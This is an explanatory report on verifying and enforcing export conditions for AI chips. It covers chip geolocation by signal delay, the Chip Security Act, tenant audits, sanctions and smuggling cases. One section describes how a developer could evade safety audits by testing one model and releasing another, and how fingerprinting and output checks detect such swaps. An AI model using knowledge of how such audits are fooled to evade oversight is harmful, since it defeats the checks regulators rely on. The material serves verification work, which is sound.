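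Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The Jakarta operator could list its 4,000 H100s on the dashboard, but nobody would have cryptographic proof that the list was genuine. The H100 hardware seems capable of supporting attestation, since Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated a location check that relies on the chip's ability to prove its identity.

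The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports. Nvidia also receives the data, and says it will gather anonymous information on faults from all its users. The May post doesn't mention BIS. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia first presented the software as a way to verify chips for Commerce Department audits on 30 November.

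Nvidia hasn't published how the software establishes a chip's location, which is the detail that matters most for such an audit. The post describes "compute zones", groups of servers that the operator has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If the dashboard only repeats what the operator entered, it is still a form of self-declaration. Nvidia has told Reuters that the software can indicate which country a chip is in, but didn't say whether this would work against smuggling. It also hasn't explained whether BIS would see the data directly or get a report from the operator, how long Nvidia would keep the data, or what would happen when a chip stopped reporting. A chip may stop reporting because someone has stolen it, because it has failed or because the operator has temporarily unplugged it, so an honest operator needs to know how quickly it must explain the gap.

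### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can report its own position, for example from satellite signals. An inspector can also estimate its location from its place in the network, such as its internet address, or from how long the chip takes to answer a message. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) calls these asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based methods. The delay-based method is the hardest to fool because no signal travels faster than light.

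The check uses landmark servers, trusted computers at known places. A landmark server in Jakarta sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server records the time between question and answer. The chip's greatest possible distance is:

Speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres from the server, which rules out both Singapore and China. From Shenzhen, about 3,300 kilometres away, an answer would take at least 22 milliseconds, and in practice well over 30, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and cables don't run straight.

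A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, since a busy network can delay a reply from the next street. The inspector would repeat the test and use several landmark servers before drawing a conclusion. Because the method gives only a rough position, the inspector could easily tell a chip in Jakarta from one in Shenzhen, but would struggle to tell whether a data centre near the border between Vietnam and China was on the Vietnamese or the Chinese side.

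Checking a chip remotely depends on its key staying secret, because another device with the key could answer in the chip's place. The chip must also be online. A site that keeps its servers off the internet for security would need in-person checks instead.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that go abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to track their AI processors and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips.

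The Senate included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to keep it and the AI Overwatch Act in the final package, which was the last approval the sponsors needed before the package goes to a vote. Eastland reports that negotiators had made only minimal changes to these measures. As of 5 December neither the Act nor the package was law.

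A chipmaker might not have to use signal delay. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also accepted periodic on-site audits and certificates from American companies that kept continuous, secure control of their chips. These alternatives suit offline sites and large American cloud companies, but they also let a chipmaker comply through the kind of paperwork checks that smugglers have already evaded. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

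Companies and lawmakers have disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do the checks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. The physics is simple and the H100 demonstration worked, so the main thing still untested is running the checks on millions of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate.

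### A chip in the right place with the wrong tenant

A location check can't show who has been renting the chips, and neither can a count of the chips in their racks. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore can't enforce BIS's new limit on computing power for companies from restricted countries, because the limit depends entirely on who the tenant is.

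The operator's records can fill much of this gap, but each kind exposes something that tenants would rather keep private.

| Record | What an auditor could learn | What the tenant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents and ownership | Whether the tenant is a barred or restricted-country company | Personal details of directors and owners |
| Invoices and chip-hours | Who pays, and for how much computing power | The size and timing of its projects |
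| Login records | Where users appear to connect from | Its employees' locations and working hours |
| Chip load, power use and traffic between chips | Whether the work looks like a large training run | Clues to the size and design of its model |
| Code, data and model weights | What the tenant is actually building | Its main trade secrets |

An auditor can learn more from these records by comparing them. For example, the operator's invoices for a 30-day month might assign 3,800 of its H100s to named tenants and list the other 200 as idle. If usage data show those 200 chips running at full load all month, the invoices leave 200 × 720 = 144,000 chip-hours unexplained. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as testing new servers, but the auditor knows to ask for one. The comparison needs only the load on each chip, which Fleet Intelligence already collects, and a list of which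 chips the operator has rented out, so the auditor doesn't have to look at anyone's code.

The comparison won't reveal a tenant listed in the accounts under a front company's name. Finding one requires identity checks, and perhaps asking why a two-person firm in Singapore spends $1 million a month on computing. Hoefer favors this kind of scrutiny of who acquires high-end chips and how they use them over tracking the chips themselves. But an operator needs both, because its tenant records are no use for chips that someone has removed from the building.

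An auditor can limit the loss of tenants' privacy by starting with ownership documents and monthly usage totals for every large tenant, and asking for login records or detailed usage data only when something looks inconsistent. As in the Jakarta clause, only BIS would get tenants' names. To check compliance with most diversion terms, the auditor would never need a tenant's code or model weights.

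### Checking safety terms

Checking a safety term requires evidence about the model as well as the chips. For example, the Jakarta clause includes a duty to report training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Usage data could reveal such a run on one operator's chips, but not a run split between several operators. Training is also getting harder to recognise from the outside, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time answering practice problems, which looks a lot like serving customers.

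In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how rival governments could check each other's large AI projects without seeing their secrets. They proposed six largely independent layers of verification, so that a government that cheated would have to get past several at once. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance this way, but that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break it.

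A developer required to test its models for dangerous abilities might test one model and release another. To make this detectable, the developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights at the time of the test, and an auditor could later compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. Changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. The auditor would still need to confirm that the fingerprinted model is the one answering users.

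*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check this from the model's answers. A trusted copy of the model processes the same prompt with the same random seed (the number that fixes its random choices), and the auditor compares its predictions with the text that the operator's chips produced. Rounding differs slightly between machines, so the method measures whether the mismatch is larger than rounding would cause. In experiments, about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to detect almost perfectly when someone had swapped in a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the weights, which few developers would give to a chip seller or a foreign government, so the copy would have to stay on hardware that both sides trusted.

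Neither technique shows that the safety test was any good. Someone competent has to choose the tests, run them and judge the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, from a review over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception. It recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. A chip seller could ask for a certificate at one of these levels, but most of the evidence behind it would come from inside the developer.

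Within a year or two, a buyer could realistically accept checks on its chip count, large tenants and approximate use of computing power. Reliable checks on what a model can do, and on whether its developer took the results seriously, are further off and depend less on hardware.

### Privacy, security and sovereignty

Operators worry that monitoring software will expose their business and their tenants. A location check needs little information, since the landmark server receives only a chip's identity and measures its response delay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, argues that such checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. This argument is fair for location checks but weaker for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia detailed data on how a competitor's data centre performs. Nvidia could address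 much of the objection by offering operators a version that sends only identity and location.

On security, Hoefer objects that any tracking system gives attackers a new target, and that a worldwide record of chip locations could reveal sensitive sites. Publishing the agent's code helps because outsiders can look for flaws before a criminal finds them, but it doesn't protect the central database. Storing only the country and deleting old readings would make that database less valuable to a thief, and military or intelligence sites could use physical audits instead of tracking.

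Hoefer also expects honest companies to bear most of the burden while smugglers find ways around the system. Some smugglers will, but they now have to keep every diverted chip offline or explain why it isn't responding to checks. When a chip doesn't respond, BIS has a reason to send one of its few officers to a particular address.

The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it said American experts had revealed location tracking and a remote shutdown function in the company's chips, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Other governments, such as Indonesia's or Brazil's, might also dislike depending on hardware that reports to a foreign company for a foreign agency's audits. They could ask to run the landmark servers themselves,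 or to receive the same results as BIS at the same time, and the United States would lose little by agreeing.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point out that, by its own terms, it can't be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under the Act, the government could learn that a chip was in Shenzhen but couldn't turn it off. However, Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill next year, which would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A foreign buyer that accepts location checks on the promise that they can't disable its chips would have good reason to wonder how long that promise will last.

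## Enforcing a broken condition

An inspector who finds servers missing from the Jakarta data centre can report the breach but can't punish the operator. The server maker can claim money under its contract or stop supplying the operator. The US government can cut the operator off from American technology, fine it, or prosecute the people responsible.

### From a warning to a prison sentence

| Sanction | Who can use it | Against whom | How fast |
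|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for correction | The seller, under the contract; BIS, by warning letter | Any party that signed the clause; anyone the EAR covers | Days |
| Damages or a fixed sum | Whoever received the promise, or a named beneficiary | The party that made the promise | Often a year or more if disputed |
| End of support and supply | Nvidia or the server maker | Direct customers, and later buyers if server makers cooperate | The same day |
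| Suspension or loss of a licence | BIS | The licence holder | At once, for goods not yet shipped |
| Entity List | A committee of US agencies | Mostly foreign distributors, operators and tenants | At once after the decision, which can take years |
| Denial order | BIS | Any company or person, American or foreign | At once, if temporary |
| Civil fine | BIS | Anyone who violates the EAR | Usually years |
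| Prosecution | Department of Justice | People and companies that American courts can reach | Usually years |

Most breaches are probably routine, such as a late report or a missing ownership record, and a deadline for fixing them is enough. A buyer shouldn't get that extra time when the breach is letting a barred tenant use the hardware, because the tenant could use a ten-day grace period to finish training its model.

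Damages are a poor remedy for diversion. A court awards them to make up for the seller's loss, and a server maker loses almost nothing when an operator rents chips it has paid for to a barred laboratory. A sum fixed in the contract, like the one in the Jakarta clause, removes the need to prove a loss. But American courts won't enforce a sum far above any reasonable estimate of the harm. English courts have been more lenient since 2015 and also consider the seller's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, so a seller that wants a deterrent may do better under English law.

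Nvidia can act faster by refusing service. It told Reuters in April 2026 that it provides no support for diverted systems, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Chinese buyers have kept paying several times the American price, so they evidently think they can manage without support. Losing future supply is worse for a company that wants to grow. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns that a supplier can cut off a customer with no official notice, so an innocent customer may have nobody to appeal to.

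BIS usually refuses licences to supply companies on the Entity List. A denial order goes further and forbids the company it names to take part in transactions involving goods covered by the EAR. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company, for up to 180 days at a time.

A denial order was much harder for the Chinese phone maker ZTE to survive than a fine. In 2017 ZTE agreed to American penalties of up to $1.19 billion over sales to Iran and North Korea, and kept trading. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved and imposed a denial order. ZTE depended on American parts, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. It then agreed to pay another $1 billion, and BIS lifted the order in July. A neocloud would probably last longer under a denial order, because the chips it already has would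 keep working.

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS impose a civil fine of up to about $374,000 per violation (after the January 2025 inflation adjustment) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The second limit matters more for AI hardware, since selling a single $300,000 server allows a fine of $600,000. A person who wilfully breaks the law faces up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation.

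### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers while posing as their final user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

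Servers with these chips needed a licence to go to China, and prosecutors say nobody had one. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Prosecutors also allege that non-working replicas stood in for missing servers during a company audit in August 2025 and a later government inspection.

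A check on electricity use might have been harder to defeat. At roughly $300,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which would draw more than 80 megawatts if they were all running. An auditor could have asked the power company whether the buyer's sites used anything close to that much.

When prosecutors announced the charges, they didn't explain what first led them to the scheme. Some of the evidence came from surveillance cameras that recorded the replicas being prepared. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The charges against the other two remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the charges were announced.

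Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says the three deceived it and has cut ties with them. One of its shareholders has sued its directors and officers, accusing them of enabling the alleged scheme (Lotshaw (2026), in *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*). Taiwan has also indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

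### The Megaspeed investigation

US authorities have not charged anyone at Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity through its own monitoring, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

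It isn't clear which condition investigators think Megaspeed may have broken. Chips may have gone to China without a licence, though Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, but its prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left the country (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Renting out chips might also be a breach under BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule, since the *Financial Times* has named Alibaba as Megaspeed's largest customer. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, but even a full count wouldn't show whether renting them out broke the rule.

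On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place. The government can list a company on the basis of risk without waiting for a trial, yet this listing still came about 17 months after Nvidia acted.

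Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that Commerce "has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The delay was part of a wider lull. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had stopped adding companies to the list after October 2025, and warned that smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia cut it off, and asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The listing names several of those subsidiaries and, unlike Nvidia's ban, binds every supplier of American technology.

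### A concluded penalty

Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for illegal exports worth about $126 million. In 2020 the US government put one of the company's customers on the Entity List. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and from there to China, without the licence that the listing required.

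The customer's name was on a public list, so noticing this breach didn't require looking far down the chain. BIS didn't say how it discovered it. The compliance staff and executives responsible no longer work for the company, which must also complete several audits and certify its compliance to BIS each year.

Applied Materials paid a fine of twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. The German company Bosch, which reported its own illegal shipments to Huawei and its affiliates, agreed in June 2026 to a fine of $36.2 million on goods worth $72.4 million, or half their value. The two cases differ in other ways, but a company weighing whether to confess would notice that Applied Materials paid four times as much per dollar of goods, and that it paid more than three years after its last illegal shipment.

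### What it takes to deter a reseller

A reseller of AI hardware is more likely to keep its promises if breaking them doesn't pay. Let B be the reseller's purchase price (about $0.6 million for a B300 system in October 2026), S the price in China (about $2.8 million), F the fine or other loss if someone catches it, and p the chance of that happening. If detection also costs the reseller the hardware, smuggling stops paying when the expected loss is greater than the expected gain:

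p × (B + F) > (1 − p) × (S − B)

This simplifies to:

p > (S − B) ÷ (S + F)

With a fine equal to the purchase price, p must exceed 2.2 ÷ 3.4, or about 65 percent.

| Loss on top of the hardware | F, in $ millions | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79% |
| Fine equal to the purchase price | 0.6 | 65% |
| Fine of twice the purchase price | 1.2 | 55% |
| Fine of twice the price in China | 5.6 | 26% |
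| Loss of future supply worth $20 million | 20 | 10% |

Losing future supply is by far the strongest deterrent here, but only for a company that expects to stay in business. A neocloud that expects years of honest profits could easily lose $20 million if it were cut off, while a shell company set up for a single deal would lose nothing. Even the neocloud might be tempted by one very large sale. If it diverted 100 systems at once, it would gain $220 million, and the chance of detection would have to be about 73 percent to deter it.

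The calculation assumes that the reseller cares only about its average profit, and it leaves out prison. It also takes reported prices at face value. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026) found sellers in Shenzhen asking more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) on 10 October, but also followed a broker who had not completed a deal in two months. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reports that some sellers were asking as much as $3.4 million by late November. People in the trade warn that many sellers are middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. If middlemen took half of the $2.2 million, a fine of $0.6 million would deter the reseller once the chance of being caught reached about 48 percent.

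The timing of detection matters even more. If investigators catch the reseller after the Chinese buyer has paid, the buyer bears the loss of the hardware. A $0.6 million fine would then leave the reseller $1.6 million better off even if detection were certain. To deter the reseller, the government also has to take back the proceeds, as it did in 2025 when the design-software company Cadence forfeited $45 million on top of a $95 million fine.

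Enforcement may reduce the number of servers smuggled, but it can also raise the profit on each one that gets through. In April 2026 a B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China, where the price had nearly doubled since late 2025. Traders told Reuters that the price had risen partly because the Super Micro prosecution had dried up supply. At April's prices, a fine of $600,000 deterred a reseller if the chance of detection was above about 28 percent, less than half of what October's prices required. A fine based on the Chinese price would at least rise as smuggling became more profitable.

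### Sellers who would rather not know

BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed shipment even if the company didn't know it was breaking the law. But many of the rules on AI chips, including the November 2026 limit on computing power, apply only if the supplier knows something about who will use the chips. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully. Salespeople therefore have a reason not to ask about an operator's tenants, because an honest answer might stop a $150 million order or leave a record that the supplier knew of a problem.

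The broad legal definition of "knowledge" limits this incentive. Cadence admitted selling to a customer that it knew or had reason to know was buying for China's National University of Defense Technology. The warning signs included equipment installed on the university's campus and staff who worked for both organisations. Such a case is much easier to prove when the company's own files contain the signs. BIS's new presumption of knowledge is meant to make cases easier to prove against sellers that have kept no files.

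Record-keeping duties help for a similar reason, because prosecutors can more easily show that a form is missing than what a sales manager was thinking. Records also let investigators trace sales down the supply chain from the top. In the Megaspeed case, investigators asked Nvidia about both direct and indirect sales, and Legal 500 expects suppliers to ask distributors and resellers for more documents about end users. A seller could still collect papers without reading them, so an auditor should sometimes pick a few tenants and ask what the seller did with their information.

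Someone inside the company may know things that aren't in its files. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips. For a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be between $25 million and $76 million, compared with the $65,000 that the quality-control manager at Swiss Automation is due. A reward that large could persuade a warehouse worker or a freight clerk to report servers that never reached their data centre, and it would make conspirators less willing to trust one another.

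Rewards could bring in more weak tips than BIS can follow up. Some employees might go straight to the government when telling the compliance team would have stopped the shipment. Others might wait for the breach, and the likely fine, to grow. Congress could reduce the incentive to wait by paying more for early reports, and the incentive to bypass the compliance team by counting an internal report as the start of the claim. Protecting employees who report is harder, because an American ban on retaliation would do little for a technician in Malaysia, who would need to be able to report anonymously.

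### Safe harbours for careful sellers

Sellers gain little from being careful if they face the same fines as careless ones. A safe harbour would protect a seller from fines if a customer deceived it despite proper checks. To qualify, a seller of AI servers might have to identify the operator and its large tenants, resolve every red flag, visit the site after delivery and report any problem within days. BIS already reduces penalties for companies that have good compliance programmes or report themselves, but these reductions are discretionary, so they reassure sellers less than a rule they can follow in advance.

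Sellers may do exactly what the list requires and give no thought to other risks. A safe harbour should therefore end as soon as anyone at the seller learns of a warning sign that the list doesn't cover. It also shouldn't protect a seller that keeps supplying a suspect customer.

Super Micro would be a difficult case. The company says it was a victim, and its compliance staff did hold shipments. But if the indictment is right, a director and a senior manager had the holds lifted. A company shouldn't be protected because its staff were careful if its own executives overruled them. A sensible rule would require someone outside sales to approve the release of any held order and record the reasons.

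### When honest tenants lose their operator

Suppose BIS puts the Jakarta operator on the Entity List because a tenant with 800 of its 4,000 H100s turned out to be a front for a barred laboratory. The tenants using the other 3,200 have done nothing wrong. Their chips will keep running for now, but the operator will struggle to get spare parts and some software updates. Tenants may need their own licences before uploading software covered by the EAR to a listed company's servers. A large tenant can move its work to another cloud, but a hospital with years of patient data in Jakarta may need months to do so.

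If the operator was deceived too, suspending the guilty tenant first would avoid much of this harm. If the operator was complicit, BIS could license enough support for existing tenants to leave in an orderly way. It similarly let ZTE maintain existing networks for about a month in July 2018 before lifting the denial order. A month would be too short for many AI tenants, so their contracts should guarantee a way to retrieve their data and models, with help from a second operator if the first fails.

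Any such relief for honest tenants gives a dishonest operator a reason to take on hospitals and universities as cover, since a government will hesitate to shut them down. BIS can limit that advantage by allowing repairs and security updates for existing honest tenants while refusing the operator any new chips or customers.
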